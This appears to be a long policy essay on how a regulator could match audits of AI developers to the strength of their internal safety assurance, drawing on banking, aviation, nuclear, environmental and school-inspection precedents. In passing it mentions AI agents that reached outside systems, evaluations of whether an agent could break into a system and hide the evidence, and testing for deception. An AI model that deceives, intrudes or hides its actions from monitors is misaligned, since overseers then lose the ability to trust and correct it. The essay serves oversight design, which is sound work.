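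Homewood and colleagues, several of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), propose a narrower outside check called a compliance review, in which an independent reviewer determines whether a developer follows its own safety framework. Many developers have published such a framework, which sets out which dangers they will test for and what they will do if they find them. To make vague promises testable, the developer can turn each one into a list of specific controls, such as holding a threat review every quarter, and the reviewer then tests a random selection of them.

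The proposal has three versions. In the minimal version, one of the Big Four accounting firms reads high-level documents such as organisation charts and board minutes, on no fixed schedule, and the company delays nothing if the firm finds a breach. In the most comprehensive version, an accounting firm works with subject experts every year, examines live systems as well as documents, and the company holds back certain actions until it complies in the key areas. Either version would let a company announce that it had passed an independent review, but only the comprehensive one would give a regulator much reason to inspect the company less.

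Compliance is also different from adequacy, as the proposal acknowledges, because a company can fully comply with a weak framework. Homewood and colleagues quote an Anthropic commitment that it "may also solicit external expert input" before certain final decisions, which a company could meet without consulting anyone. A regulator could use a compliance review to learn whether a company keeps its commitments, but would have to judge separately whether those commitments are adequate.

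### A company that reports many problems

The number of problems a company reports is a poor measure of its internal assurance. Suppose two developers each have 50 serious faults. The first has good internal checks that find 80% of them, so it reports 40. The second finds 10% and reports five. A regulator that ranked the companies by their reports would send more inspectors to the first and leave the second alone, and both would learn that they can attract fewer inspectors by looking less hard for faults.

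Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research describes a related dilemma for outside assessors. If an assessor makes its best guess about whatever a company doesn't disclose, a company doing worse than that guess gains by staying silent. If the assessor assumes the worst, its scores become less credible. AI Lab Watch, a website that rated AI developers, once gave Google a poor security score because Google had disclosed little about its security, which made the ratings less credible to some people at Google DeepMind.

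A regulator needs to know what share of the existing faults a company has found. It can't just reward long lists, because a company that reports 40 problems may have 400. An outside auditor can estimate the share by searching for faults without seeing the company's list, then comparing the two. Suppose the auditor finds ten faults at each of two developers. If the first had already logged eight of its ten and the second only one, their checks probably catch roughly 80% and 10% of faults. Ten faults is a small sample, but it is enough to tell these two companies apart.

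The estimate will overrate the company's assurance if the company and the auditor both miss the same difficult faults. It also requires a log that the company can't edit after the auditor arrives. But it measures the control risk of both companies without planting faults, and a long list of problems now counts in the first company's favour.

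## What makes a company's self-assessment honest?

A developer whose internal team has logged 40 serious faults still has to decide what to tell the regulator. An outside auditor can catch some omissions, but a regulator with few auditors mostly has to rely on what the company reports. The regulator can at least set penalties and rewards so that the company is better off disclosing faults than hiding them.

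### When admitting a fault pays

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell set out the standard theory in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). A firm that has broken a rule can report itself and pay a reduced penalty, or stay silent and risk the full one. If it cares only about money, it reports when

reduced penalty ≤ chance of getting caught × full penalty

For the developer in the earlier example, staying silent costs $15 million on average (a 30% chance of a $50 million penalty), so it will report itself if the reduced penalty is $15 million or slightly less.

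The regulator loses almost no deterrence this way, because a company thinking of breaking the rule expects to pay about $15 million with or without the scheme. Self-reporting also reduces the number of investigations. If 20 companies out of 100 have broken the rule and the regulator investigates 30% at random, it has to carry out 30 investigations without self-reporting. With self-reporting, the 20 violators come forward and the regulator investigates 30% of the other 80, which takes 24.

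If the scheme works perfectly, those 24 investigations will find nothing, so a regulator short of staff will be tempted to cut them. But if the chance of getting caught falls to 10%, staying silent costs a violator only $5 million on average, so violators won't confess and pay $15 million. The regulator could get violators to report again by lowering the reduced penalty to $5 million, but then breaking the rule would also cost only $5 million.

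When detection is rare enough, no discount on the penalty will persuade a developer to report a fault, because admitting it also has costs. Suppose bad publicity and delays cost the developer $5 million whether it confesses or gets caught, and getting caught adds a $50 million penalty. Even with a full amnesty, confessing costs $5 million. Staying silent has an expected cost of $55 million times the chance of getting caught, so the developer stays silent if that chance is below about 9%.

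The White House accord carries no legal penalty, and a developer that discloses a fault is certain to get publicity it might have avoided by staying silent. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI still disclosed that their models had reached outside systems. Perhaps they expected the news to come out anyway, or thought a failed cover-up would look much worse than the incident. Both motives would be weaker for a fault that only the company's own staff could discover.

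The theory also assumes that the firm knows what it has done. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) describes the usual worry that firms avoid self-auditing for fear that regulators will use the findings against them. An AI developer could likewise skip a biosecurity test whose result it would have to report. A regulator that requires developers to report test results therefore needs to require the tests too.

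### Discounts that backfire

Enforcement agencies often reward companies for making misconduct easier to find. *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) examines what happens when misconduct is profitable even after the fine.

In their main example, the authorities have a 40% chance of detecting the misconduct in each period. The company can adopt a compliance programme that raises this chance, and every extra five percentage points takes 10% off the fine, up to 40%. The company profits most by raising the chance to 60%, which gets it the full discount. The misconduct then lasts 1.67 periods on average instead of 2.5, but the smaller fine makes it more profitable while it lasts, so the company does nearly three times as much of it. Expected harm rises by 22%. If the authorities had required the same programme without offering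 a discount, expected harm would have fallen by 28%.

With a fine half as large, the same discount reduces harm by only 17%, because 40% off a small fine changes the company's behaviour less. But harm starts much higher with the smaller fine, and Admati and colleagues conclude that raising the fine would do more good. These figures illustrate a model and don't measure any industry. They also concern deliberate misconduct, whereas many of an AI developer's faults will be accidents.

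Still, the example is a warning for a regulator who wants to reward candour with fewer audits. The company in the model at least has to accept a higher chance of detection to get its discount. Fewer audits would lower the chance of detection, which gave the company a reason to be candid. The regulator can avoid this problem by reducing the fine for an admitted fault while auditing the company as often as before. It can also make reporting compulsory for the most important information. US power plants must report their emissions of key pollutants hourly, and they face penalties if they lack a working reporting system.

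### Who confessed to the EPA

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) introduced a bargain of this kind in 1995. Under its Audit Policy, the agency reduces or waives penalties for a company that finds a violation through voluntary checks, reports it within 21 days and, in most cases, corrects it within 60. Violations that caused serious harm and repeats of recent violations don't qualify. Nearly 3,500 facilities reported violations between 1997 and 2003.

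Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found in a 2008 study that facilities were more likely to report their own violations after a recent inspection or enforcement action, as the theory predicts, because a recent visit makes detection seem more likely. Pfaff and Sanchirico compared self-reported violations with those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The self-reported violations were typically relatively minor, and more often involved a failure to report something properly. Pfaff and Sanchirico therefore question the EPA's claim that the policy's record shows its success. Some of the difference arises because the policy excludes serious violations, but a regulator that counted self-reports would still overestimate how much it was learning.

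For setting audit intensity, it matters more whether a company's reporting of its own violations predicts good behaviour later. Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, studied 19,986 facilities covered by the Clean Air Act, of which 688 had reported their own violations. They matched each self-reporter with facilities in the same industry that had the same numbers of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the previous two years. They then compared how the numbers of inspections and of abnormal releases of toxic chemicals, such as those from a ruptured tank, changed in the two groups over the next five years.

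| Self-reporting facilities | Abnormal releases | Inspections |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20% fewer | 17% fewer |
| With a clean recent record | 23% fewer | 23% fewer |
| With recent violations or enforcement action | No clear change | No clear change |

The EPA had not promised self-reporters fewer inspections, and its inspectors disagreed about what self-reporting said about a company. One told the researchers that she would be less suspicious of a company that reported itself, while another would be more suspicious, because a facility that makes one mistake is probably making others. On average, though, inspectors reduced their visits to the facilities that went on to have fewer accidents and kept up their visits to the rest.

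This evidence is encouraging, but it doesn't come from an experiment. A facility that hired a better environmental manager might both report its own violations and have fewer accidents, and matching facilities on past inspections wouldn't reveal that. Facilities also count their own releases, so the main outcome is self-reported too. The difference in releases between facilities with clean and poor records is only borderline statistically significant (p = 0.06). The final version of the study, Toffel and Short (2011), concludes that self-reporters did improve and that the lighter enforcement was warranted. But even the facilities with clean records received about three-quarters of the inspections they could otherwise have expected.

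### Claiming the top rating

In most self-assessments, a company tells the regulator that its controls are strong. A regulator that matches audits to internal assurance rewards that claim with lighter audits. Das, Yu and Zhang analyse this situation in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026), with applicants for welfare benefits and loans as their main examples.

In the model, each participant has a true type, from low to high, and claims a type that may be false. Higher claims earn larger rewards. The regulator announces how likely it is to audit each claim. An audit always reveals whether the claim is true, and a participant caught lying receives a penalty at least as large as the reward. An outcome is an equilibrium if no participant would gain by changing its own claim. If there are several equilibria, the regulator plans for the one that is worst for the regulator.

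Under any audit plan, participants who deserve a rating below some cutoff lie, and those above it tell the truth. Someone who deserves a high rating can get a good reward honestly, while someone who deserves a low one has little to lose by making a false claim. Because of this pattern, Das and colleagues can get as close as they like to the best plan by checking a fairly short list of candidates. In their simulations, the best plans concentrate audits on the higher claims and don't audit the lowest claim, since nobody gains by claiming a lower rating than they deserve.

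The result is bleaker if the regulator has a fixed budget of audits. Everyone claiming the top rating is an equilibrium under any audit plan if

number of audits ≤ number of participants × (top reward − second-highest reward) ÷ penalty

Suppose 100 companies rate their own assurance as low, medium or high, which saves them $1 million, $2 million or $3 million in audit costs, respectively, and a false claim carries a $5 million penalty. The threshold is 100 × 1/5, or 20 audits. If the regulator can carry out only 15 and every company claims the top rating, each has a 15% chance of being audited. A medium company that claims to be high then expects to gain $2.25 million ($3 million minus $0.75 million), more than the $2 million it would get by being honest. Each additional false claim also lowers the chance that the others will be audited. With 30 audits, the medium company would expect to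 gain only $1.5 million from the same claim, so it would do better to be honest.

A regulator that can't afford more audits could reduce the extra reward for the top rating. If a high rating saved $2.5 million instead of $3 million, the threshold would fall to 10 audits.

The model assumes so many participants that no single claim affects the totals, but only six companies signed the accord. Das and colleagues leave smaller groups and imperfect audits for future work. Imperfect audits could matter a great deal for AI. If an audit exposed only half of the false claims and never condemned a true one, the threshold in the example would double to 40. A penalty for lying also does little about a developer that sincerely overrates itself because its tests are bad.

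### Banks that estimate their own risk

Banking provides the best evidence of what companies do when they can profit from a favourable self-assessment. Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, known as capital, so that shareholders absorb losses before depositors do. Riskier loans require more capital. Under Basel II, a 2004 international agreement, large banks could get permission to calculate their capital requirements from their own estimates of how likely borrowers were to default. A lower estimate let a bank hold less capital against the same loan.

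Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied the results in Germany in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022). German banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, so the researchers could compare loans under the old and new rules. Banks systematically underreported risk, and those with more to gain underreported it more. In a 2016 working-paper version, actual default rates exceeded the banks' estimates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Loans made under the new system defaulted more often than those under the old one, although the banks' estimates gave them lower capital requirements.

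The banks also charged higher interest on those loans, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk but didn't report it. A regulator of AI could look for similar mismatches. If a developer reports that its agent is very unlikely to take harmful actions, but doesn't let the agent touch the company's production systems without a human watching, that restriction is probably better evidence of what its staff believe.

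In *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), Matthew Plosser and João Santos compared US banks that shared the same large loan and each estimated the borrower's chance of default. Banks with less capital tended to give lower estimates. Across a bank's portfolio, the difference could reach one percentage point, enough to raise its main capital ratio by as much as 33%, for example from 9% to about 12%. These banks' estimates also explained less of the interest rates on their loans, which suggests that the estimates contained less real information.

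The least trustworthy numbers therefore came from the banks that most needed good ones. The AI equivalent might be a developer whose test results fall just below the level that would delay a release, particularly if a competitor has just launched a better model.

If a regulator copied the second study's method by asking several developers to evaluate the same model, it would test their competence more than their honesty. Each bank in that study had its own money in the shared loan, whereas a developer has little reason to overrate another company's model.

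### A limit on what a self-assessment can earn

In 2017 the Basel Committee, which brings together bank supervisors from the main financial centres, agreed on a limit called the output floor. Banks can still use their own models, but their total risk-weighted assets (loans and other assets, adjusted for risk) can't fall below 72.5% of the figure from the regulators' standard formula. Suppose a bank must hold capital equal to 8% of its risk-weighted assets, which are €1 billion under the standard formula and €500 million under its own models. It would need €80 million in capital using the formula and €40 million using its own models, but the floor raises the €40 million to €58 million.

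The floor limits the damage from a lie or a mistake, even if no supervisor ever finds it, but it doesn't make banks more honest. A bank that should report €1 billion but reports €800 million still gets the full benefit. Once the floor binds, a bank with truly safe loans gets no credit for making them safer, and it could make somewhat riskier loans without needing more capital. The Committee also stopped banks from using their own models for some risks, including operational risk, which covers losses from events such as fraud and system failures.

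To apply this to AI audits, the regulator would first set a standard amount of auditing based on facts that are hard to dispute, such as how capable a company's models are and how many people use them. If the standard were 40 person-weeks and the company's self-assessment implied that 10 would be enough, a floor of 72.5% of the standard would still require 29. There is no particular reason to use 72.5% for AI, and a regulator that can't check the self-assessment at all should probably set the floor at 100%.

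### Admissions and self-awarded ratings

Toffel and Short explain the value of a confession with the economic idea of a costly signal. A signal separates good companies from bad ones only if bad companies would lose too much by sending it. Reporting a violation can meet this condition because it invites the regulator to look more closely, which a company with much worse to hide may not dare to do. Joining a voluntary programme often requires almost nothing. The EPA advertised its WasteWise programme as free and flexible, and a company could join by filling in a short online form and do nothing more.

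A company's favourable rating of its own safety assurance is weak evidence, because a developer with poor assurance can write "our safeguards are robust" as easily as one with excellent assurance, and has more to gain by doing so. An admission that the company's monitoring missed hundreds of an agent's actions is more informative, because it gives customers and regulators a reason to worry. A regulator can reasonably count such an admission in the company's favour when judging its internal assurance, but should check a favourable rating, especially if accepting it would spare the company a lot of auditing.

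Companies that learn this will look for things they can admit without losing much, as the many minor violations reported to the EPA suggest. The regulator therefore has to ask what the developer gave up by making each admission. A developer gives up very little by announcing a flaw that outside researchers published the week before, but a lot by reporting one that nobody outside the company could have found and delaying a profitable release to fix it.

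## How is a company's rating turned into frequency and depth?

A regulator that has rated a developer's internal assurance as strong, and has good reason to believe the rating, still has to decide how deeply to examine the company's work, how often to return and whether to announce its visits. Aviation authorities have written the most explicit rules about depth, while the rules for banks, airlines and nuclear plants deal mainly with frequency.

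### Depth: checking an aircraft design

An aircraft manufacturer carries out most of the tests and analyses of a new design itself, and the aviation authority chooses which of them to check. In the European Union, point 21.B.100 governs this choice, and the UK kept a version of it after leaving the EU. The UK version, *21.B.100 Level of involvement*, requires the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) to estimate how likely a design is to break a requirement without anyone noticing, and how much harm that could do.

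The detailed method is in the CAA's guidance on the rule, *AMC 21.B.100(a)*. The manufacturer divides its evidence into items, each a group of tests and documents that makes sense to assess separately. It then proposes how much of each item the authority should check, and the authority makes its own decision.

The authority first rates the manufacturer's performance as high, medium, low or unknown. It bases the rating on audits of the company, the company's record on earlier projects and the early stages of the current one. A company new to the authority is rated "unknown", which has the same effect as "low". The authority also decides whether the item is novel and whether it is complex. It combines these three judgments to rate the likelihood of an undetected breach, from very low to high.

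Next the authority decides whether a breach would be critical, for example because a failure of the part could contribute to a catastrophe. Likelihood and criticality together put the item in one of four risk classes. For critical items, the results are:

| Manufacturer's performance | Neither novel nor complex | Novel or complex, but not both | Both novel and complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
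| Medium | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
| Low or unknown | Class 3 | Class 4 | Class 4 |

A non-critical item goes one class lower, except that class 1 stays at class 1.

In class 1 the authority checks none of the evidence for the item. In class 2 it typically reviews a small portion of the data and attends few tests or none. In class 3 it reads a large amount of data and attends some tests, and in class 4 it also interprets test results in detail and attends many tests. A memorandum from the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA (2024), applies these classes to test flights that measure an aircraft's handling and performance. EASA's own crew flies none of the planned test points in class 1, a small number in class 2, a larger subset in class 3 and a large number in class 4.

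A wing structure with a familiar, simple design is critical because the aircraft can't fly without it. For this structure, a high performer gets class 1 and a low or unknown performer gets class 3, so a good record spares the manufacturer a large document review and some witnessed tests. For a flight control system that is both novel and complex, a high performer gets class 3 and a low or unknown performer gets class 4. Here a good record only reduces how many tests the authority attends and how closely it studies the results. A medium performer also gets class 4, so it gets no benefit from its rating.

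Some of this narrowing occurs because the table stops at class 4, so a poor performer whose item is already novel can't go any higher when the item is also complex. But there is a good reason for the high performer's rise from class 1 to class 3. A company's record shows how well it does the kind of work it has done before. Years of building sound wings are much weaker evidence that a company can build a new kind of control system, because it may not know how such a system fails.

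The CAA counts a technology as novel if it is new to the applicant, even if every competitor already uses it. Familiar work can also count as novel if the company has stopped passing on its know-how internally, and the authority considers how long ago the company last did a similar project. Applied to AI, this would mean that a developer's biosecurity safeguards became novel again if the team that built them left, even if the code stayed the same.

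The method also lets a manufacturer reuse an identical, well-proven item without the authority checking it again. The item has to be independent of the aircraft type, and its design, operation and installation have to be basically the same as before. An AI developer that put last year's output filter around a much more capable model wouldn't qualify, because how well the filter works depends partly on the model. Much of what matters most in a frontier system is critical, novel and complex, so even a developer with an excellent rating would often be in class 3.

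When the authority is unsure, it should assume the worse answer, so it should treat an item as complex if it can't yet tell whether it is. If an item involves several technical specialities, the authority should use the company's lowest rating among them. For example, an AI developer might be excellent at testing for cyberattacks and poor at testing for deception. The authority would then use the poor rating for an evaluation of whether an agent could break into a system and hide the evidence.

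Even in class 1, the CAA may inspect any of the evidence, and by default it checks a few things, such as new airworthiness limitations (mandatory limits that keep the aircraft safe to fly). It can also sample project files from every class during its general surveillance of the company, which could reveal that a high rating was wrong. The manufacturer must report difficulties that might change the level of involvement, and the CAA must revise the level when new information noticeably changes the risk.

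### The FAA's scoring sheet

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) once used points to decide how closely to oversee a software project. Under its *Software Approval Guidelines* (Order 8110.49, 2003), the assessor started with the software's level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to D, where it would be minor. For levels A to C, the assessor then scored 25 items covering the company's certification experience, software development ability and past results, the current project, and the engineers the FAA had authorised to approve work on its behalf.

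A company could score up to 212 points. It got 10 points for experience with the relevant software standard if it had completed at least five projects under it, and zero if it had completed none. It got another 10 if its development team averaged more than four years' relevant experience, and 10 more if it was highly cooperative and open.

Level A projects got high involvement up to 130 points and medium involvement above that. Level B projects got high involvement below 80 points and medium involvement at 80 or above. Level C projects got medium involvement up to 130 points and low involvement above that, and level D projects got low involvement whatever their score. The FAA recommended at least two on-site reviews for high involvement and at least one for medium. Low involvement typically meant no on-site reviews and little or no reading of documents at the office.

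When points are added up, a good record can offset a project's novelty and complexity. System complexity, software complexity and design novelty were worth only 10 points each, and simpler or more familiar projects scored higher. A level B project that scored zero on all three could still reach 182 points with full marks elsewhere. It would then get medium involvement, the same as a routine project at that company. This couldn't happen under the CAA's table, where novelty and complexity raise the risk class of a critical item even for the best performer.

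The FAA partly fixed this with an exception. If new technology raised a question that might need new FAA policy, a level A or B project typically got high involvement regardless of its score. In the order, the FAA also advised engineers with too many projects to use the software level and the system's novelty to decide which ones got more attention. That advice is sensible, but it seems inconsistent with a scoring sheet on which novelty was worth 10 points out of 212.

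In April 2017 the FAA removed the chapter that contained the scoring method. The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2017) attributed the change to the need to align with the agency's general order on risk management. It also cut detailed instructions on software reviews to allow more flexibility. The worksheets moved to an appendix. In the FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018), they are optional examples that may include criteria that don't fit every project.

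The FAA gave no evidence in its stated reasons that the scores had led it to send engineers to the wrong projects, so this history is weak evidence about whether scoring works. For AI, a small table still seems a better starting point than a long scoring sheet, because anyone can see what a developer gains from a good rating and where the rating stops helping. A table requires judgement too, since someone has to decide what counts as novel. The CAA allows its staff to move an item up or down a class if they justify and record the change.

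### Frequency: longer cycles for banks and airlines

US law generally requires a full on-site examination of every insured bank at least once every 12 months (Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, 2018). A smaller bank that meets certain conditions can go 18 months instead. In 2026 Congress doubled the size limit for the longer interval from $3 billion in assets to $6 billion. Sanneh (2026) reported in *Regulators allow more banks to opt for 18-month exam cycle* that up to 188 more banks may qualify. If they all switched, examiners would carry out about 125 examinations of them a year instead of 188.

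The law firm Sheppard's *Federal Reserve Expands 18-Month Examination Cycle Eligibility For Banks Under $6 Billion* (2026) lists the conditions a bank supervised by the Federal Reserve must meet to qualify for the 18-month cycle. Examiners must have given the bank one of the top two grades out of five, both overall and for its management. The bank must also be well capitalised, have no formal enforcement action outstanding and satisfy restrictions on changes of control. It loses eligibility if it stops meeting any condition. The Federal Reserve can also examine a qualifying bank sooner if, for instance, its finances get worse.

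Under Federal Reserve guidance reposted by RegAlert, a newly formed bank stays on the 12-month cycle until it has had two full examinations. This is stricter than relying on one good first examination, and would suit an AI company whose internal audit team is only a few months old.

The size limit is the condition most relevant to AI. A bank with $50 billion in assets can't get the longer cycle no matter how well it is run, presumably because its failure would do much more damage. By that logic, a regulator might offer longer gaps between audits to a company that adapts existing models for hospitals, but refuse them to a frontier developer with an equally good internal team.

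Banks on the longer cycle still get full examinations, so the concession reduces the frequency of examinations but not their depth, as Heyes's model of firms that hide violations implies it should. Regulators also monitor these banks remotely between visits, according to STL.News' *Fed Eases Examination Rules for Community Banks* (2026). Remote monitoring can reveal worsening financial figures, but it is less likely to reveal that a capable head of internal audit has resigned. Economists have used earlier versions of the size limit to study whether banks perform worse when examiners come less often.

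Under EU Regulation 965/2012, the national authority must normally complete its programme of audits and inspections of an airline within a cycle of at most 24 months. The authority can extend the cycle to 36 months if, over the previous 24, the airline has managed its safety risks effectively, shown full control over changes to its operations, had no findings at the most serious level and made all required corrections on time. It can extend the cycle to 48 months if the airline also has an approved system for continuously reporting its safety performance and compliance to the authority. It can shorten the cycle if the airline's safety performance declines.

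An airline therefore gets the longest cycle partly by telling the authority more. An AI regulator could similarly give a developer with a good record fewer full audits in return for continuous reports of safety incidents, failed tests and changes to its monitoring systems. Because the company would produce these reports itself, someone would have to check a random sample of them against its original files. Otherwise, the regulator would be using the company's unverified account of its own safety to decide how often to audit it.

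An AI developer would also find it much harder to meet the condition about controlling changes. An airline may add a new aircraft type every few years, but a developer may change its models or safeguards every week, so any cycle measured in years is doubtful for AI.

### A minimum for every nuclear plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives every operating nuclear plant the same baseline of inspections and adds more when a plant's performance declines, so a plant can't earn a longer inspection cycle of its own. Under the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), inspection findings and performance indicators are coloured by safety significance: green for very low, white for low, yellow for moderate and red for high. The colours determine the plant's column in the NRC's action matrix.

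| Column | Why a plant is there | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All results are green, apart from any white findings the plant identified itself | Baseline inspections |
| 2 | White results | Also inspects the plant's own analysis of the causes |
| 3 | One yellow result | Also assesses for itself how far the problem extends |
| 4 | Several yellow results or one red | Carries out a broad inspection, including safety culture, and records the plant's commitments to improve |
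| 5 | The NRC lacks reasonable assurance that the plant can or will operate safely | Orders a shutdown |

A single red finding is enough to put a plant in column 4, but leaving is slow. Even after inspectors close the original findings, the plant stays there until it has made the improvements listed in a formal letter and the NRC has inspected them. For up to two years afterwards, the NRC can keep some of the extra oversight, including up to 200 more hours of inspection. The system resembles Harrington's two groups of firms, but with several steps and a known route back. Judging by Cason and Gangadharan's experiment, that route probably matters as much as the threat of extra oversight.

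In January 2026 the NRC made the matrix more lenient. Under its *Staff Requirements* (2026) on proposals known as SECY-25-0045, white findings that a plant identified itself no longer count, although inspectors still follow them up. This gives plants less reason to avoid looking for faults and admitting them. The NRC also decided that several white findings would no longer put a plant in column 3. That change is harder to defend, because several small faults in different parts of a plant can be signs of one badly run maintenance department. The NRC still expects a plant with several white findings in the same area of safety to look for a shared cause.

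The NRC then lowered the baseline itself. Its *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) puts the existing baseline at 2,012 inspection hours a year for a typical site with two reactors. It proposes changes that, together with others, would cut those hours by 38%, to about 1,250, while keeping at least two resident inspectors at every site. The commissioners approved the main changes in March, and the 38% cut also includes proposed reductions in security inspections, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*.

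The staff argued that the industry had become safer. The number of events that could have led towards a serious accident fell by about 60% over 25 years. Since 2020, the average rate of emergency reactor shutdowns has been roughly half that of the programme's first five years, despite a slight recent rise. The average number of findings more serious than green has been about 70% lower per year since 2015 than before, although some of that decline occurred because the NRC re-evaluated how it grades security findings.

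The shutdown figures are good evidence, because a shutdown is easy to count and doesn't depend on how hard inspectors look. But all of these improvements happened while the NRC was inspecting for about 2,000 hours a year, close to the old level, so they can't show how plants will behave with 1,250.

The NRC's Jeremy Groom defended the cuts by pointing out that inspections of security, radiation protection and emergency preparedness produce few findings, because the plants have good practices in those areas. But plants might keep up those practices because they expect inspections. In *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has*, Nilsen (2026) quotes an NRC staff member who said inspectors "have found stuff the plants did not find", including some significant safety problems. The same person didn't expect the cuts to cause a major accident.

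The NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), the commissioners' March decision on the baseline proposals, provides for later reviews and lets the staff increase inspections again if safety declines significantly. It also moves the team inspection of how plants identify and resolve their own problems to once every three years, with two fewer inspectors and a narrower scope. This inspection tests internal assurance more directly than any other part of the baseline. It would have been a good candidate for more hours, because the NRC lets column 1 plants fix their own problems on the assumption that they can find them.

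Lowering the baseline for the whole industry also rewards the sites that contributed least to the better averages, because every site gets the same reduction. With about 95 reactors, one poor performer has little effect on the average. If a regulator of six AI developers lowered the baseline because the group was improving, it would also cut audits of the weakest developer, which could be a sixth of the industry.

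### Scheduled and surprise visits

Inspections can deter a company much less if it knows when they are coming, even if they are just as frequent. The developer described earlier could save $10 million a year by cutting back its internal testing, but would face a $50 million penalty if caught. Suppose an inspector notices the cutback only if it is in effect on the day of the visit. If the inspector comes every December, the developer can cut back for 11 months, restore its testing in time for the visit and save about $9.2 million a year without getting caught.

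Now suppose the inspector has a one-in-twelve chance of visiting in any given month. The average is still one visit a year, but each month of reduced testing saves the developer about $0.8 million and carries an expected penalty of about $4.2 million, so the developer does better by testing all year.

The gaps between random visits vary. In this example, there is a 12% chance of no visit for two years, which is a problem for a regulator that needs recent information about every company.

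Felipe Varas, Iván Marinovic and Andrzej Skrzypacz analysed this trade-off in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (2020). In their model, a firm's quality depends on its past effort, and the firm wants a good reputation, which depends on what inspections reveal. Just after a scheduled inspection, the firm has little reason to make an effort, since much of the benefit will have faded by the next one. Random inspections work better if the regulator mainly wants to keep the firm working hard, because the next inspection is always equally likely to be soon. If the regulator mainly wants to know the firm's current quality, regular inspections are better. When it cares about both, the best plan can combine random and regular inspections.

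The firm in this model, like the signatories of the White House accord, faces no fine. It works hard only to protect its reputation, and that incentive fails if redactions keep customers and the public from learning what the inspector found.

Eric Zou found real behaviour of this kind in *Unwatched Pollution* (2021). Under the Clean Air Act, many American air monitors took a reading only once every six days, on a schedule that the EPA published in advance. Zou used satellite measurements to show that particle pollution was about 1.6% higher on average on days when the monitors were off. The gap was larger when a city was at high risk of breaking the air quality standard. Cities were also more likely to issue air quality warnings, which ask people and businesses to pollute less, on days when the monitors were running.

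An average of 1.6% is small, but the monitors measured the air of a whole area, which no single factory controls. A developer has much more control over what an auditor sees. For example, it could assign extra staff to review alerts from its monitoring system during the audit and return those staff to other work the following week.

Audits tied to a model's release are even more predictable than an annual visit, because the company chooses the release date. A developer could prepare its best evidence for launch day and neglect monitoring its internal models for the rest of the year.

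A full audit of a frontier developer can't easily be a surprise, since the auditors need security clearance, computing resources and time with busy staff. A regulator could schedule the full audit and add short random visits to check simpler things, such as whether the monitoring system is switched on, whether someone is reading its alerts and whether this month's tests have run. If each developer had a one-in-twelve chance of a visit each month and a visit took one inspector a day, the visits would take an average of one working day a year for each developer.

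## What happens when trusted organisations are checked less?

The NRC cut its baseline inspections too recently for anyone to know how nuclear plants will respond. England's schools are an older and more drastic case. From 2012 to 2020, the Department for Education exempted primary and secondary schools from routine inspection if Ofsted, the national inspectorate, had rated them "outstanding", the highest of its four grades. According to Ofsted's *A return to inspection* (2022), the department wanted to reduce the burden of inspection and give good schools more freedom.

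### The "outstanding" schools

Ofsted could still inspect an exempt school if it had concerns. It looked for warning signs in exam results, staffing data and complaints. A big change at a school, such as taking on an extra age group, could also prompt an inspection. In 2018/19 Ofsted inspected 11% of exempt schools. But about 1,400 of the 3,900 schools that were outstanding in 2012 kept the grade for all eight years without an inspection. Some exempt schools left local authority control and became academies, which were legally new schools but inherited the exemption from the schools they replaced.

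Normal inspections resumed in September 2021. Over the next school year, Ofsted gave full graded inspections to 371 formerly exempt schools, on average more than 13 years after their last one. Only 17% kept the top grade, while 62% fell to "good" and about a fifth to one of the two lowest grades. Tes' *Ofsted* (2022) reported that 308 schools lost the top grade, and quoted the chief inspector, Amanda Spielman, as saying that "removing a school from scrutiny does not make it better".

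Ofsted began with the schools it hadn't inspected for longest, so the 371 may not be typical, and later groups did better. We therefore can't conclude that 83% of these schools got worse because nobody was checking them. The figures for 2022/23 come from Ofsted's *Main findings* for August 2023, and those for autumn 2023 from its *Main findings* for December 2023.

| Formerly exempt schools inspected in | Kept "outstanding" | Fell to the two lowest grades |
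|---|---|---|
| 2021/22 | 17% | 22% |
| 2022/23 | 20% | 13% |
| Autumn 2023 | 36% | 5% |

Shorter gaps between inspections might explain the improvement, but one piece of evidence counts against this. FFT Education Datalab (2022) looked at 104 of the secondary schools inspected in 2021/22. Those that had gone longest without an inspection kept the grade 35% of the time, compared with 25% for the whole group. If schools got worse the longer they went without inspection, these schools should have kept the grade less often than the rest. Perhaps they were unusually good, since they had gone so long without giving Ofsted a reason to visit.

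The later results have other possible explanations, several of which Whittaker collects in *More ‘outstanding’ schools keep top Ofsted grade, but why?* Schools had more time to recover from the pandemic and to learn what inspectors now wanted. Inspectors may also have become more reluctant to downgrade schools after a coroner ruled that an inspection had contributed to a headteacher's death. Ofsted said there was "no clear reason".

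The most serious objection to the 83% figure is that Ofsted had changed what it was measuring. When the exemption ended, 82% of the exempt schools had never been inspected under either of Ofsted's two most recent frameworks. About a fifth had last been graded in a lighter format of inspection that Ofsted used between 2006 and 2009. The framework introduced in 2019 put more emphasis on the curriculum and made the top grade harder to get. A school could therefore lose the top grade without having changed, and Schools Week noted that the reports on downgraded schools included a warning about this. Ofsted accepts that it can't easily tell how much the schools changed or when.

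A fairer comparison uses schools inspected in the same year under the same framework. In 2023/24 Ofsted made ungraded visits to some outstanding schools, and inspectors recorded whether a full inspection might lower the grade. Ofsted's *Main findings* (2024) reports such doubts at 38% of the formerly exempt schools and 26% of the others. The second group includes nursery and special schools, which may differ in other ways. The exempt schools in this comparison had also had a graded inspection more recently than the 371. Still, the 12-point difference suggests that the exemption did much less damage than the headline figure implies.

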